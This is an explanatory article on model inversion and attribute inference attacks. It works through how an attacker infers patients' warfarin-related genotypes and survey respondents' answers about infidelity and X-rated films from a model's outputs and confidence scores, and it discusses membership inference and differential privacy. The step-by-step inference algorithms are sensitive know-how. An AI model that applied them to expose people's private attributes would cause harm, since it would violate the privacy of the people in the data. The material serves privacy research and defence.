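# Model Inversion Attacks and the Inference of Sensitive Attributes from Model Outputs

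## What is a model inversion attack, and whose privacy is at stake?

In a model inversion attack, someone uses a machine learning model's output to infer information about its input. A hospital may publish a model trained on patients' records but keep the records private, and a company may let customers query a model without showing them the survey answers it was trained on. Model inversion is one way this private information can still leak.

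The term "model inversion" comes from Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), who showed in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* that an attacker could infer patients' genetic markers from their doses of the blood thinner warfarin. They pointed out that medical datasets of this kind are often shared only with researchers, while the models built on them appear in published papers.

### Models, training data and access

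Most of the models under attack are *supervised* models. A supervised model is a function that takes in a list of attributes, also called features, and returns an output:

y = f(x₁, x₂, …, x_d)

The attributes x₁ to x_d might be a patient's age, weight and genotype, or the pixels of a photograph. The model is a regression if its output y is a number, such as a dose, and a classifier if y is a label from a fixed list, such as "high risk" and "low risk" or the names of a firm's employees. Developers start with training data, which are records that hold both the attributes and the right answer, and use a training algorithm to adjust the function until its outputs come close to those answers.

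The people in the training data are a sample from a larger population, such as all patients who take a certain drug. A person whose record was in the training data is a *member*, and anyone else from the same population is a *non-member*. A good model predicts accurately for both because it has learned patterns that hold across the population. A model *overfits* if it does much better on members than on non-members, because some of what it has learned is specific to the training records.

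Attackers can also know something about the population. The simplest such knowledge is a *marginal distribution*, which is how common each value of one attribute is, regardless of other attributes. For example, 60 per cent of a population might carry one variant of a gene, 30 per cent a second and 10 per cent a third. Someone who knows only these figures can guess the most common variant for everybody and be right 60 per cent of the time. Fredrikson and colleagues gave their attacker such figures because medical researchers commonly publish them.

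The attacker's access to the model also varies. With *black-box* access, an attacker can submit inputs and read the outputs, as any customer of an online prediction service can. Some services return only a label, while others add a *confidence score* for each possible label, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the label is correct. With *white-box* access, the attacker also sees the inside of the model, above all its parameters, the numbers set by training. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) found that some commercial services let a model's owner decide whether customers could download it or only query it. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey that puts the definitions of privacy attacks into a common form, notes that a model that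 runs on customers' own devices gives white-box access to any malicious customer.

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are used loosely. In its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes the training data in what a white-box attacker knows. That would make little sense for an attack on a member, since an attacker who already has the records doesn't need to infer their contents. "Black-box" is used even more loosely. In *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) complain that researchers apply it both to a service that returns only a label and to one that returns the gradient, which measures how much the output would change with a small change in each input. If the model is linear, a single gradient query reveals all its weights.

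### What counts as a breach

Fredrikson and colleagues described model inversion in 2014 as the use of a model to predict "unintended (sensitive) attributes used as input to the model". The model is meant to predict an output from attributes, but the attacker works backward from the output to learn an attribute that nobody meant to disclose. This input value is called the *sensitive attribute*, such as a genotype, a diagnosis, or an answer to an embarrassing survey question.

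Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Robust Privacy*. A health service on a user's phone takes in several facts about her, including her body mass index, and outputs whether it recommends insulin. An observer sees the recommendation and knows her age, gender and height from a public profile. If he can query the same model, he can enter those facts, try different body mass index values, and keep the ones that produce the recommendation he saw. The more strongly the recommendation depends on body mass index, the fewer values remain. He doesn't need confidence scores or access to the model's parameters.

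An attacker can also start from the true value of what the model predicts, instead of the model's output. In the warfarin study, the attacker knew the patient's actual stable dose, which the model was built to predict. The attacker reasons the same way but must allow for the model's errors, because the true and predicted doses will seldom match exactly.

This notion of a breach applies whether the inference succeeds because the model has retained something about one particular patient or because the model reflects a fact of human biology. Much of the later dispute is about that difference.

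### Two attacks under one name

Researchers now use "model inversion" for two kinds of attack. In *attribute inference*, the attacker knows some or all of a person's other attributes and infers the one missing sensitive attribute, as in the warfarin and insulin cases. In *input reconstruction*, the attacker builds a whole input that the model associates with a class or an output. In 2015, for example, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used a person's name and access to a face recognition system to produce a recognisable picture of that person's face.

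What a reconstruction reveals depends on what the classes represent. In face recognition, each class is one person, so a typical image of the class resembles that person. A classifier that separates cats from dogs would yield a typical cat, which reveals nothing private about anyone. An inferred attribute always belongs to a specific person, because the attacker starts with other details about that person.

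Both attacks infer inputs from outputs, and "model inversion" is a convenient name for both, with good precedent. *Black-box Model Inversion Attribute Inference Attacks on Classification Models* (Mehnaz, Li and Bertino, 2020) calls attribute inference "one kind of model inversion attacks", and Oksuz and colleagues treat it as partial inversion, in which the attacker recovers one hidden attribute rather than the full record.

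Other recent work defines these terms differently. The latest edition of the NIST taxonomy (March 2025) says that model inversion attacks "reconstruct class representatives from the training data of an ML model", and it treats attribute inference as a separate attack on "sensitive attributes of a training data record". Jin and colleagues also reserve "model inversion" for reconstruction, though they acknowledge that others count attribute inference as a form of model inversion. *SoK: Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "model inversion" as another name for data reconstruction and classifies attribute inference as a subset of membership inference.

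The choice of words affects what counts as an attack and what a claimed defence covers. Under NIST's definitions, an attacker who infers the genotype of a patient who was *not* in the training data has committed neither attack, because the patient has no training record and a genotype is not a class representative. A defence reported to stop "model inversion" may have been tested only on faces, which doesn't show whether it would keep a diagnosis secret.

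### Who is exposed

Model inversion can expose people in three different positions, though writers on machine learning privacy often assume that the person at risk is in the training data.

Members gave their records for training, perhaps on a promise of confidentiality, and the model may fit those records more closely than other people's. Salem and colleagues define attribute inference as an attack on members, and the 2014 study assumed that the target's record was in the private dataset.

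If a gene and a drug dose are correlated throughout the population, a model that captures the correlation helps an attacker infer the gene of any patient whose dose he knows, even if that patient's data was not used to train the model. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) likens this to "spooky action at a distance" and argues that the maker of a useful model cannot prevent it, though that claim is still disputed.

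The woman with the insulin recommendation is in a third position. She is a user, and the information at risk is what she typed into the finished model. The onlooker can reason the same way whether or not her record was also in the training data. He needs only the model's output, which Jin and colleagues suppose he might get from a shared screen, a log file or an action that visibly follows from it.

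One person can be in two of these positions, as when a patient whose record went into the training data later consults the model, but the remedies still differ. Withdrawing a record from the training data can help a member, but it does nothing for someone who never had a record there and little for a user whose answers leak one at a time. Oksuz and colleagues therefore ask researchers to name the caller who queries the model, the data subject whose record is at stake, and the adversary. They cite an attack by Luo and colleagues on services that report how much each attribute contributed to a prediction. The attacker first submits his own queries to learn how these reports relate to the inputs, then applies what he learned to a report about another customer. Describing him only as having "black-box access" would omit that he also needs that customer's report.

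### Membership inference and differential privacy

Model inversion is easy to confuse with *membership inference*, another attack on trained models. In membership inference, the attacker already has a complete record and wants to find out whether it was in the training data. Even a yes-or-no answer can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a dosing model only on patients with a certain disease, an attacker who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns that the neighbour has the disease. The attack works because models often behave differently on the records they were trained on, for example by giving them higher confidence scores.

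Membership inference by definition concerns the training data, whereas attribute inference can succeed equally well on people whose data the model's developers never had. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* that if attribute inference works better on people in the training data, an attacker can turn it into a membership test. The attacker hides an attribute he already knows, runs the inference, and takes a correct result as a sign that the record was in the training data. Yeom and colleagues found no comparable result for turning membership inference into attribute inference.

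The best-known formal protection for training data is *differential privacy*. It is a property of the training algorithm, which has to involve some randomness, usually in the form of added noise. Write A for the algorithm and A(S) for the model that it produces from a dataset S. The algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets S and S′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set R of possible results,

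Pr[A(S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ R]

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result. The probability can change by a factor of at most about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε is 1, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. Some writers say two datasets "differ in one record" when adding or removing a record turns one into the other, while Yeom and colleagues mean that one record is replaced with another. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so an algorithm that guarantees ε for adding or removing a record guarantees 2ε or better for replacing one.

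The inequality limits what the model can reveal *because* a given person's record was in the data. Fredrikson and colleagues therefore described it as a protection against attempts to discover who was in the training set, and noted that it does not explicitly aim to keep attributes private. The guarantee does not cover non-members, who have no record in S. Jin and colleagues point out that differentially private training also does not directly limit what a single prediction reveals about the query behind it. Such training might still hinder model inversion in practice, which researchers have had to test by experiment.

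One central question is how much the model adds to the attacker's knowledge. A raw success rate does not measure this. If 2 per cent of people have a disease, an attacker who answers "healthy" for everyone is right 98 per cent of the time without any model. Salem and colleagues therefore judge an attack against a *baseline*, the success rate of an attacker who has the same prior knowledge but no access to the model. Yeom and colleagues prefer to compare the attacker's success on members of the training set with his success on the general population. The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion, because a model that reveals a gene equally well for everyone may add a great deal by Salem's measure but adds nothing by Yeom's. The other central question is whether anyone can prevent the model from adding to the attacker's knowledge and still have a model worth using, since a prediction that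 did not depend on the inputs would be of no use to the people it is meant for.

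## How does the attack infer a gene from a drug dose?

Warfarin slows the clotting of blood, and doctors prescribe it to prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat or a replacement heart valve. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. *Being precise with anticoagulation to reduce adverse drug reactions* (Cross, Turner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the dose patients need varies by up to twentyfold, which makes it hard to choose. Doctors usually start everyone on the same dose, measure how long each patient's blood takes to clot, and adjust the dose over weeks or months until the clotting time stays within a target range. The dose that keeps it there is the *stable dose*, and the attacker in the 2014 study starts from this number.

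### Why the dose depends on two genes

The body needs vitamin K to make clotting factors, and it recycles the vitamin with an enzyme encoded by the gene VKORC1. Warfarin works by blocking that enzyme. Everyone has two copies of the gene, and each copy has either the letter G or the letter A at one position in its control region, so the possible genotypes are G/G, A/G and A/A. The A variant makes the gene less active, so the body produces less of the enzyme and needs less warfarin to block it.

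The second gene, CYP2C9, encodes a liver enzyme that breaks down the more potent of warfarin's two mirror-image forms. The common version is *1. Cross and colleagues report that version *2 slows the breakdown by 30 to 40 per cent and version *3 by 80 to 90 per cent. The drug then stays in the body longer, so a smaller dose is enough. Each person has two copies of the gene, so the three versions give six possible genotypes.

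Cross and colleagues attribute 20 to 25 per cent of the variation in stable dose among Asian and white patients to the VKORC1 variant, and about 10 to 15 per cent to CYP2C9. Together, the two genes and the clinical facts account for nearly 60 per cent. A patient's dose is therefore evidence about her genes, but far from conclusive, because diet, other illnesses and missed pills can also change it.

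Researchers have built hundreds of models that predict the dose from such facts. Fredrikson and colleagues chose the one that the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium (IWPC) published in *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009). The consortium fitted it to 4,043 patients and checked it on another 1,009 by counting how often the prediction came within 20 per cent of the actual stable dose. The model is a linear regression, which adds up a fixed contribution from each attribute. Johnson, Caudle and colleagues (2016) print the whole equation in the supplement to a warfarin dosing guideline. Its main terms are:

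√(weekly dose in mg) = 5.6044 − 0.2614 × (age in decades) + 0.0087 × (height in cm) + 0.0128 × (weight in kg) − 0.8677 (if VKORC1 is A/G) or − 1.6974 (if A/A) − 0.9357 (if CYP2C9 is *1/*3) …

The remaining terms cover the other CYP2C9 genotypes, race and a few interacting drugs. For a 60-year-old white man who is 175 cm tall, weighs 80 kg, takes none of those drugs and has two copies of the common CYP2C9 variant, the predicted dose depends on his VKORC1 genotype. The equation predicts about 43 mg a week for G/G, 33 mg for A/G and 24 mg for A/A.

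The equation gives 32 mg for a man who is A/G at VKORC1, but also for a man who is G/G at VKORC1 and *1/*3 at CYP2C9. To choose between these explanations, an attacker who knows the dose has to know how common each genotype is and allow for the equation's errors.

### What the attacker holds

Fredrikson and colleagues give their attacker five things:

- black-box access to the dosing model;
- statistics on how far the model's predictions tend to be from the truth;
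- the marginal distribution of every attribute;
- the patient's stable dose;
- some of the patient's other attributes.

The first three are often public. This includes the error statistics, because most statistical software estimates the spread of a regression's errors and authors often publish the figure. Only the last two concern the patient herself. The study tested two levels of attacker knowledge about her. In the "basic" version, the attacker knows her age band (one of eight), race, height and weight. In the "all" version, he has her whole record, including her medical history and other medicines, but not her genotype.

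He doesn't have the records the consortium used to train the model, and he has never seen a table that links genotypes to doses. He can learn about that link only from the model.

### The algorithm for a perfect model

Fredrikson and colleagues first imagine a model that never makes a mistake, so that its prediction always equals the patient's stable dose. Their algorithm for this case, which they call A₀, has four steps:

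1. List every possible record that agrees with the attributes the attacker knows. The unknown attributes, including the genotype, take every possible combination of values.
2. Run each record through the model and discard those whose predicted dose differs from the patient's. If none remain, stop without an answer.
3. Give each remaining record a weight by multiplying together the marginal probabilities of its values.
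4. Add up the weights of the records that share a genotype, and return the genotype with the largest total.

The justification starts from the definition of conditional probability. Write x_t for the target attribute, x_K for the known attributes, y for the dose and C for the records left after step 2. Let p be the true joint distribution, which gives the probability of every complete combination of attributes and dose. The probability that the target has the value v is the share of the remaining probability that belongs to records with that value:

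Pr[x_t = v | x_K, y] = Σ p(x′, y) over x′ in C with x′_t = v, divided by Σ p(x′, y) over all x′ in C

The denominator is the same for every v. It can't change which v comes out on top, and the attacker can ignore it.

The numerator is harder, because the attacker doesn't know p. He knows only the marginals, and many joint distributions share the same marginals. If 30 per cent of patients are A/A and 10 per cent take a certain heart drug, the proportion who are both could lie anywhere from nothing to 10 per cent. Fredrikson and colleagues fill the gap with the principle of *maximum entropy*. Entropy measures how spread out and uncertain a distribution is, and the principle is to choose, among all the distributions that fit the known facts, the one with the most of it. They cite the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who called this choice "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". If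 the known facts are the marginals, the maximum-entropy distribution treats every attribute as independent of the others, since any correlation would be an extra fact that the attacker doesn't have. The joint probability then becomes a simple product:

p(x, y) = p(y) · p₁(x₁) · p₂(x₂) · … · p_d(x_d)

In the example, 3 per cent of patients would be both A/A and on the heart drug. The factor p(y) is the same for every record and drops out as well. What remains is the total that the algorithm computes in step 4:

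score(v) = Σ p₁(x′₁) · … · p_d(x′_d), over x′ in C with x′_t = v

Taken literally, the product also implies that the dose is independent of the genes, which is false and would make the attack pointless. The attacker accounts for this dependence in step 2 by discarding every record that the model maps to a different dose.

### Allowing for the model's errors

The model may predict 37 mg from the true record of a patient who takes 32 mg, and step 2 of A₀ would then discard her true genotype along with the wrong ones. The second algorithm, A_π, therefore keeps every record that agrees with the known attributes, but gives less weight to records whose predicted dose is a worse fit for the patient's real one.

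The weight comes from the error statistics, written π. For a true dose y and a predicted dose y′,

π(y, y′) = Pr[the true dose is y, given that the model predicts y′]

For a classifier, the attacker can read this weight off a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true label occurs with each predicted one. For a linear regression, the attacker assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution with the published standard deviation σ. The weight is then the height, at the patient's actual dose, of a normal curve centred on the prediction.

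The derivation changes in one place. The joint probability of a record and a dose is the probability of the record times the probability of the dose given the record. The attacker takes the second factor from π, which amounts to assuming that the model's prediction captures everything the record implies about the dose. For the first factor he again uses the product of marginals. He picks the value v that maximises

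score(v) = Σ π(y, f(x′)) · p₁(x′₁) · … · p_d(x′_d), over all x′ that agree with x_K and have x′_t = v

This is Bayes' rule. The marginals are the attacker's beliefs before he sees the dose, π measures how well each candidate fits the dose, and the sum averages over everything else he doesn't know. The marginals of the known attributes appear in every term and cancel.

The sum can have many terms if many attributes are missing. Fredrikson and colleagues could compute it in full because the categorical attributes in the warfarin data have few values and the numerical ones, such as age and weight, divide naturally into bands. For larger problems, they suggest estimating the sum from a random sample of records.

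### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a model predicts a weekly dose of 35 mg for people with no copy of a gene variant, 25 mg for people with one copy and 15 mg for people with two. Its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 mg. In the population, 35 per cent of people have no copy, 35 per cent have one and 30 per cent have two. The attacker knows that the patient takes 18 mg a week and knows everything else the model uses.

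For each genotype, the attacker measures how well the predicted dose fits the actual dose by computing exp(−(y − y′)² / 2σ²), the height of the bell curve relative to its peak. Here y − y′ is the difference between the two doses, and 2σ² is 128. He multiplies each result by the genotype's marginal probability, then divides by the total for all three genotypes so that the probabilities add up to 1.

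| Copies of the variant | Predicted dose | Distance from 18 mg | Fit | Marginal | Fit × marginal | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 mg | 17 mg | 0.105 | 0.35 | 0.037 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 25 mg | 7 mg | 0.682 | 0.35 | 0.239 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 15 mg | 3 mg | 0.932 | 0.30 | 0.280 | 0.50 |

Before the attacker saw the dose, two copies was the least likely genotype. Now it is his best guess, though he has an even chance of being wrong. He has also learned that the patient almost certainly has at least one copy, which the guess alone doesn't show.

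In this case, the procedure reduces to two cut-offs. The attacker guesses two copies for anyone who takes less than about 19 mg, one copy between 19 and 30 mg, and none above 30 mg. If the model and its error statistics are right, he will be correct for about 64 per cent of the population, compared with 35 per cent if he ignored the dose and made the same guess for everyone.

A less accurate model helps the attacker less. With a standard deviation of 20 mg instead of 8, the same patient's probabilities become 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. These are close to the marginals, and the attacker's best guess is now one copy.

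Missing attributes have a similar effect, and the formula contains a sum to account for them. In an example with the standard deviation back at 8 mg, one person in five carries a variant of a second gene that lowers the predicted dose by another 10 mg. The attacker doesn't know who carries it, so each genotype of the first gene now covers two candidate records. A patient with no copy of the first variant would have a predicted dose of 35 mg without the second variant and 25 mg with it, and 25 mg is much closer to her actual dose of 18 mg. After adding the probabilities of both records for each genotype, the attacker gets 0.13, 0.45 and 0.42 for zero, one and two copies, and his best guess changes from two copies to one.

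### In what sense the rule is optimal

Fredrikson and colleagues call their algorithm optimal in the sense that it makes the fewest mistakes on average, if every mistake counts equally. It does this by guessing the most probable value. But it takes its probabilities from the maximum-entropy distribution, so the guarantee applies to an attacker who knows the marginals, the model and its error statistics, but nothing about how the attributes are correlated. If the attributes are in fact strongly correlated, the attacker's real error rate can be very different from the one the algorithm minimises, and Fredrikson and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may then perform poorly.

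The attributes in the warfarin data are correlated, and the most obvious correlation is between VKORC1 genotype and race, which the attacker knows. Cross and colleagues report that the A variant of VKORC1 makes up about 13 per cent of gene copies among African-Americans, 40 per cent among white people and 92 per cent among Asians. If a person's two copies are independent draws from those pools, about 85 per cent of Asian patients are A/A, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of African-American patients. The algorithm starts with the same genotype marginal for every patient. It enters the patient's race into the model, but the race terms only adjust the predicted dose slightly and don't affect the starting probability of each genotype.

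An attacker could improve on the published attack by looking up genotype frequencies by race and using them in the same formula, since they would give him a much better first guess. The availability of these frequencies also weakens the study's comparison with guessing from marginals, and later researchers disputed whether that was the right baseline.

### What the experiment found

The IWPC collected its data at 21 sites in nine countries and later released it, with names removed, to researchers. Fredrikson and colleagues used it as a stand-in for the many similar datasets that hospitals keep private. They dropped patients whose VKORC1 or CYP2C9 genotype was missing and kept the consortium's split of the rest, which left 2,644 patients for training and 853 for validation. They fitted a linear model to the training group, then ran A_π on each patient. They hid the genotype and gave the attack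 the patient's stable dose, along with either the basic or the full background information.

"Privacy in Pharmacogenetics" compared the attack with two other ways of predicting the genotype. The lower benchmark was guessing the most common genotype for everyone. The upper benchmark, called "ideal", was a classifier trained on the patient records solely to predict the genotype. The attacker could not build this classifier because he doesn't have the records.

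Always guessing the most common VKORC1 genotype was right only 36 per cent of the time, because the three genotypes were almost equally common (about 36, 34 and 30 per cent, according to Fredrikson and colleagues' conference slides). The attack was right up to 58 per cent of the time, a gain of 22 percentage points. With full background information, it was about 5 points less accurate than the ideal classifier, which was trained on the real records. The attacker therefore got roughly four-fifths of the improvement possible with direct access to those records. Part of the remaining gap may come from the attack's independence assumption, since the ideal classifier can learn how genotype varies with race.

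The study also reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a method's probabilities separate the genotypes from one another. It is 0.5 for uninformed guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The attack on VKORC1 had a slightly higher AUC than the ideal classifier. Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that the attack was better at recognising the rarer genotypes and somewhat worse overall.

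The attack predicted CYP2C9 no better than guessing the most common genotype, which was right 75 per cent of the time. The ideal classifier did no better either, and in one configuration the attack was 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the guess. The AUC was slightly above 0.5, so the dose contained some information about the gene, but too little to improve accuracy.

Fredrikson and colleagues attribute this to the limits of linear models. The formula suggests another reason: the rarer variants of CYP2C9 have a large effect on dose, but few people carry them. The biggest genetic term in the consortium's equation is for patients with two copies of *3. If 75 per cent of patients have the common genotype and 10 per cent have *1/*3, the attacker should guess *1/*3 only when the dose is at least 7.5 times as probable under *1/*3 as under the common genotype. For the 60-year-old from earlier,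 assuming an error of 8 mg, the dose would have to fall below about 26 mg a week to pass that test, even if the attacker knew that the man was G/G at VKORC1. The attacker doesn't know this, and an A/A genotype at VKORC1, which gives a predicted dose of 24 mg, would better explain such a low dose. An attribute can therefore have a large effect on the model's output and still be hard to infer, if the values that produce the effect are rare and something more common has the same effect.

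The study also compared members with non-members. The attack on VKORC1 was 3 percentage points more accurate on the training group than on the validation group, and its AUC was 4 points higher. For CYP2C9 the differences were 1.5 and 2 points. These gaps could have resulted from how the consortium had divided the patients, so Fredrikson and colleagues repeated the comparison over 100 rounds of cross-validation, which splits the data differently each time. On average the attack still did significantly better on the training group (p < 0.01).

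This difference in success between members and non-members is the *member gap*. It shows that the attacker could learn slightly more from the model about the people who had supplied its data. But the gap is small compared with the total gain of up to 22 points over guessing, so the attacker could have learned most of the same information about a patient whose record the consortium never held. The same study then attacked differentially private versions of the model and used them to simulate clinical trials.

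### The doctor's dose and the model's dose

The adversary uses the warfarin dose recorded in the dataset, not the dose the model predicts. In *A Methodology for Formalizing Model-Inversion Attacks*, Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues point out that doctors settled on the recorded dose after treating the patient, and that the model's prediction only approximates it. Descriptions of the attack often get this wrong. Jin and colleagues, for example, write that the adversary uses the model's output, "the predicted dosage". Wu and colleagues' own introduction loosely calls the warfarin dose "the model output", which may have added to the confusion.

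An attacker who saw the model's exact prediction could mount a much stronger attack using A₀, because the model's output for the true record would match that prediction perfectly. For the 60-year-old in the earlier example, the eighteen combinations of the two genes give eighteen different predictions, although the closest pair are less than a tenth of a milligram apart. If the attacker knew the man's other attributes and saw his predicted dose to two decimal places, he could determine both genotypes with certainty, including the CYP2C9 genotype that the real attack could not infer. Rounding the prediction to a dose that a pharmacy can supply would remove much of that precision.

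The real attack is less precise, but the attacker doesn't need to see the model's prediction for the patient, and her clinic may never have run the model on her. He might learn her actual dose from a pill bottle or a pharmacy record, and he needs the model only to interpret it. Hiding or blurring individual predictions would protect someone whose prediction might leak, like the user of the insulin service, but it wouldn't protect a patient whose actual dose is already known, as long as the attacker can still query the model or look up its equation.

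### When the attack must fail

If the model doesn't use an attribute, the attack can't recover it. Every value leads to the same predicted dose, so every value fits the patient's actual dose equally well, and the formula returns the value that is most likely under the marginals. A model that depends only very slightly on the attribute is nearly as safe, because its errors are much larger than the differences between the predictions.

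Fredrikson and colleagues give another case, in which the model uses the attribute but reveals only one bit of it. Suppose the attribute is a number from 1 to 1,000, with every value equally common, and the model reports only whether it is above 500. This rules out half the numbers, so an attacker guessing the exact number is right once in 500 tries instead of once in 1,000, which is still negligible. The protection depends on what is sensitive. If the secret is whether a test result crosses the threshold for a diagnosis, that single bit reveals it.

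Wu and colleagues worked out exactly how much the attacker gains in a simplified setting. Every attribute and the output is a yes or a no, every combination of attributes is equally common, and the attacker knows the model's true output and all the attributes but one. He runs the model twice, once with the missing attribute set to yes and once with it set to no. If the two outputs differ, the output he observed tells him the answer. If they are the same, he can only toss a coin. His chance of success is therefore

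1/2 + I/2

where I is the probability that changing the attribute would change the output for a randomly chosen person. No other strategy does better in this setting. If I is 0 he is left guessing, and if I is 1 he is always right.

A model can use all its inputs and still have a very low I. For example, a model with ten yes-or-no attributes might output "yes" only if all ten are "yes". Changing one attribute then affects the output only when the other nine are all "yes", which happens for one person in 512. An attacker who knows the output and the other nine attributes can infer the tenth with a probability of just over 50 per cent, averaged over everyone, but the attack always works on that one person in 512. A "yes" output reveals all ten attributes, even to an attacker who knew none of them beforehand.

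## What more can an attacker learn from confidence scores, and can whole faces be recovered?

The warfarin attacker had only one published figure, the spread of the model's errors, for judging how far to trust its predictions. Many classifiers reveal more by returning a confidence score with each prediction, and some services also publish how many training records fit each part of a model. In their 2015 paper, Fredrikson and colleagues used such numbers to infer people's answers to intimate survey questions and to produce pictures of people's faces from their names.

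### Survey answers from a decision tree

The survey attacks target *decision trees*. A decision tree sorts records by a series of tests on their attributes, such as "over 45?" or "smokes?". Each result sends the record down a branch until it reaches an end point, or leaf. The tree predicts the label that was most common among the training records that reached the same leaf.

Fredrikson and colleagues used two trees that users had published on BigML, a commercial service. One predicted how people like their steak cooked, using a survey of 553 people by the news site FiveThirtyEight that also asked whether they had ever cheated on a partner. The other predicted how happy people are in their marriage, using the General Social Survey, a large US survey that also asked whether they had watched an X-rated film in the past year. Dropping incomplete records left 332 people in the first survey and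 16,127 in the second. The attacker knows a person's other answers, including the one the tree predicts, and wants to infer their answer about cheating or X-rated films.

With black-box access, he runs the warfarin algorithm almost unchanged. He enters each possible value v of the sensitive answer, notes the label y′ that the tree predicts, and compares it with the person's real label y. A confusion matrix replaces the normal curve:

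score(v) = Pr[the tree predicts y′, given that the true label is y] × p₁(v)

As before, p₁ is the marginal distribution, and the attacker picks the v with the highest score.

With white-box access on BigML, the attacker also sees how many training records followed each path through the decision tree. Suppose what the attacker knows about a man leads to a point where the tree splits on infidelity. Ten training records with similar answers reached that point, and nine took the "yes" branch. If the man is one of those ten, there is a 90 per cent probability that he answered "yes", compared with about 17 per cent for all respondents.

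Fredrikson and colleagues combine the counts with the marginal distribution. As written, their formula divides a sum of counts by the same sum, so it would return only the marginal. The program they tested presumably differed from the printed formula.

They measured *precision*, the share of the attacker's "yes" guesses that are right, and *recall*, the share of true "yes" answers that the attacker finds. All figures are percentages.

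| Method | Infidelity: accuracy | Precision | Recall | X-rated films: accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, with counts | 86.4 | 100 | 21.1 | 80.3 | 100 | 0.7 |
| Black-box | 85.8 | 85.7 | 21.1 | 80.0 | 38.8 | 1.0 |
| "No" for everyone | 82.9 | none | 0 | 82.0 | none | 0 |
| Tree trained to predict the sensitive answer | 99.8 | 100 | 98.6 | 80.3 | 61.5 | 2.3 |

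The 82.0 is probably a misprint for 80.2, since an attacker who never wrongly guesses "yes" must be at least as accurate as one who guesses "no" for everyone.

The white-box attacker's perfect precision is based on few people. In the steak survey, it works out to 12 correct guesses among about 57 people who had admitted cheating. The black-box attacker also found 12, but wrongly identified two others as cheaters. In the larger survey, the white-box attacker identified roughly 20 of some 3,200 people who had watched an X-rated film. Fredrikson and colleagues attribute the low recall to the marginals. About four in five people answered "no", so the attacker guesses "yes" only when the evidence is very strong, and he can be confident in those few guesses.

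Everyone in these tests was a member of the training set, because the published trees were trained on each full dataset. To test the attack on non-members, Fredrikson and colleagues trained 100 new trees on random halves of the data and attacked both halves. Membership raised precision by as much as 70 percentage points and recall by as much as 20. In the warfarin study, accuracy was only 3 points higher for members. The warfarin regression summarises thousands of patients in a few coefficients, while a count of ten at a tree's branching point describes ten particular people and may be a poor guide to anyone else.

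### Two attacks that need only queries

An attacker with black-box access doesn't see the counts. In *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues (2022) devised two attacks that work without them. Both rely on the idea that a model's prediction is more likely to be correct, and its confidence score higher, when the attacker enters the true value of the sensitive attribute, because the model was trained on that value together with the rest of the record.

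The first attack uses confidence scores. The attacker knows the person's other attributes and true label. He queries the model once for each possible value of the sensitive attribute and applies three rules:

- If only one value gives the correct label, he chooses that value.
- If several values give the correct label, he chooses the one with the highest confidence score.
- If every value gives a wrong label, he chooses the one with the lowest confidence score, where the model is least sure of its mistake.

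He doesn't use the marginals, so he has no built-in preference for the common answer.

The second attack needs only labels:

1. The attacker queries the model about many people, trying every value of the sensitive attribute for each of them.
2. He keeps the people for whom exactly one value gives the correct label, and assumes that this value is the true one.
3. He trains a classifier of his own on these people to predict the sensitive attribute from their other attributes and their true label.
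4. He applies this classifier to everyone he wants to know about.

Rounding the confidence scores does not stop this attacker, because he never uses them. But he needs to know much more about the population than the warfarin attacker did, because step 1 requires the other attributes and the true labels of a large group of people. His assumption in step 2 is also unreliable. On a decision tree for marital happiness, it was right for 1,555 of 2,387 people, or 65 per cent.

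Mehnaz and colleagues compared both attacks with the 2015 black-box attack. They trained new trees on the marital happiness data and on the Adult dataset, US census records often used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For Adult, the sensitive attribute was whether the person was married. The table gives each attack's precision and recall in per cent, and its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect guesses and 0 for guesses no better than random.

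| Attack | X-rated films: precision | Recall | MCC | Marriage: precision | Recall | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 black-box | 20.5 | 4.3 | 0.00 | 88.1 | 22.4 | 0.30 |
| Confidence scores | 25.4 | 49.4 | 0.11 | 86.0 | 45.4 | 0.44 |
| Labels only | 21.1 | 59.1 | 0.04 | 86.4 | 44.8 | 0.44 |

For the films, 19.8 per cent of people answered "yes", so an attacker who guessed "yes" for people at random would have a precision of 19.8 per cent. None of the three attacks has much higher precision than that. The new attacks find many more of the true "yes" answers, mostly because they guess "yes" far more often.

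The 2015 attack fails on this tree because its formula reverses a conditional probability. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the true label given the prediction, which the warfarin attack used, but the 2015 formula uses the probability of the prediction given the true label. Mehnaz and colleagues' tree predicts "very happy" for 91 per cent of people, including 84 per cent of those who had called themselves only "pretty happy". The reversed probability therefore favours whichever answer leads to the prediction "very happy", whatever the person had said about her marriage. On the income data, the tree usually gets both labels right, so the reversal does less damage.

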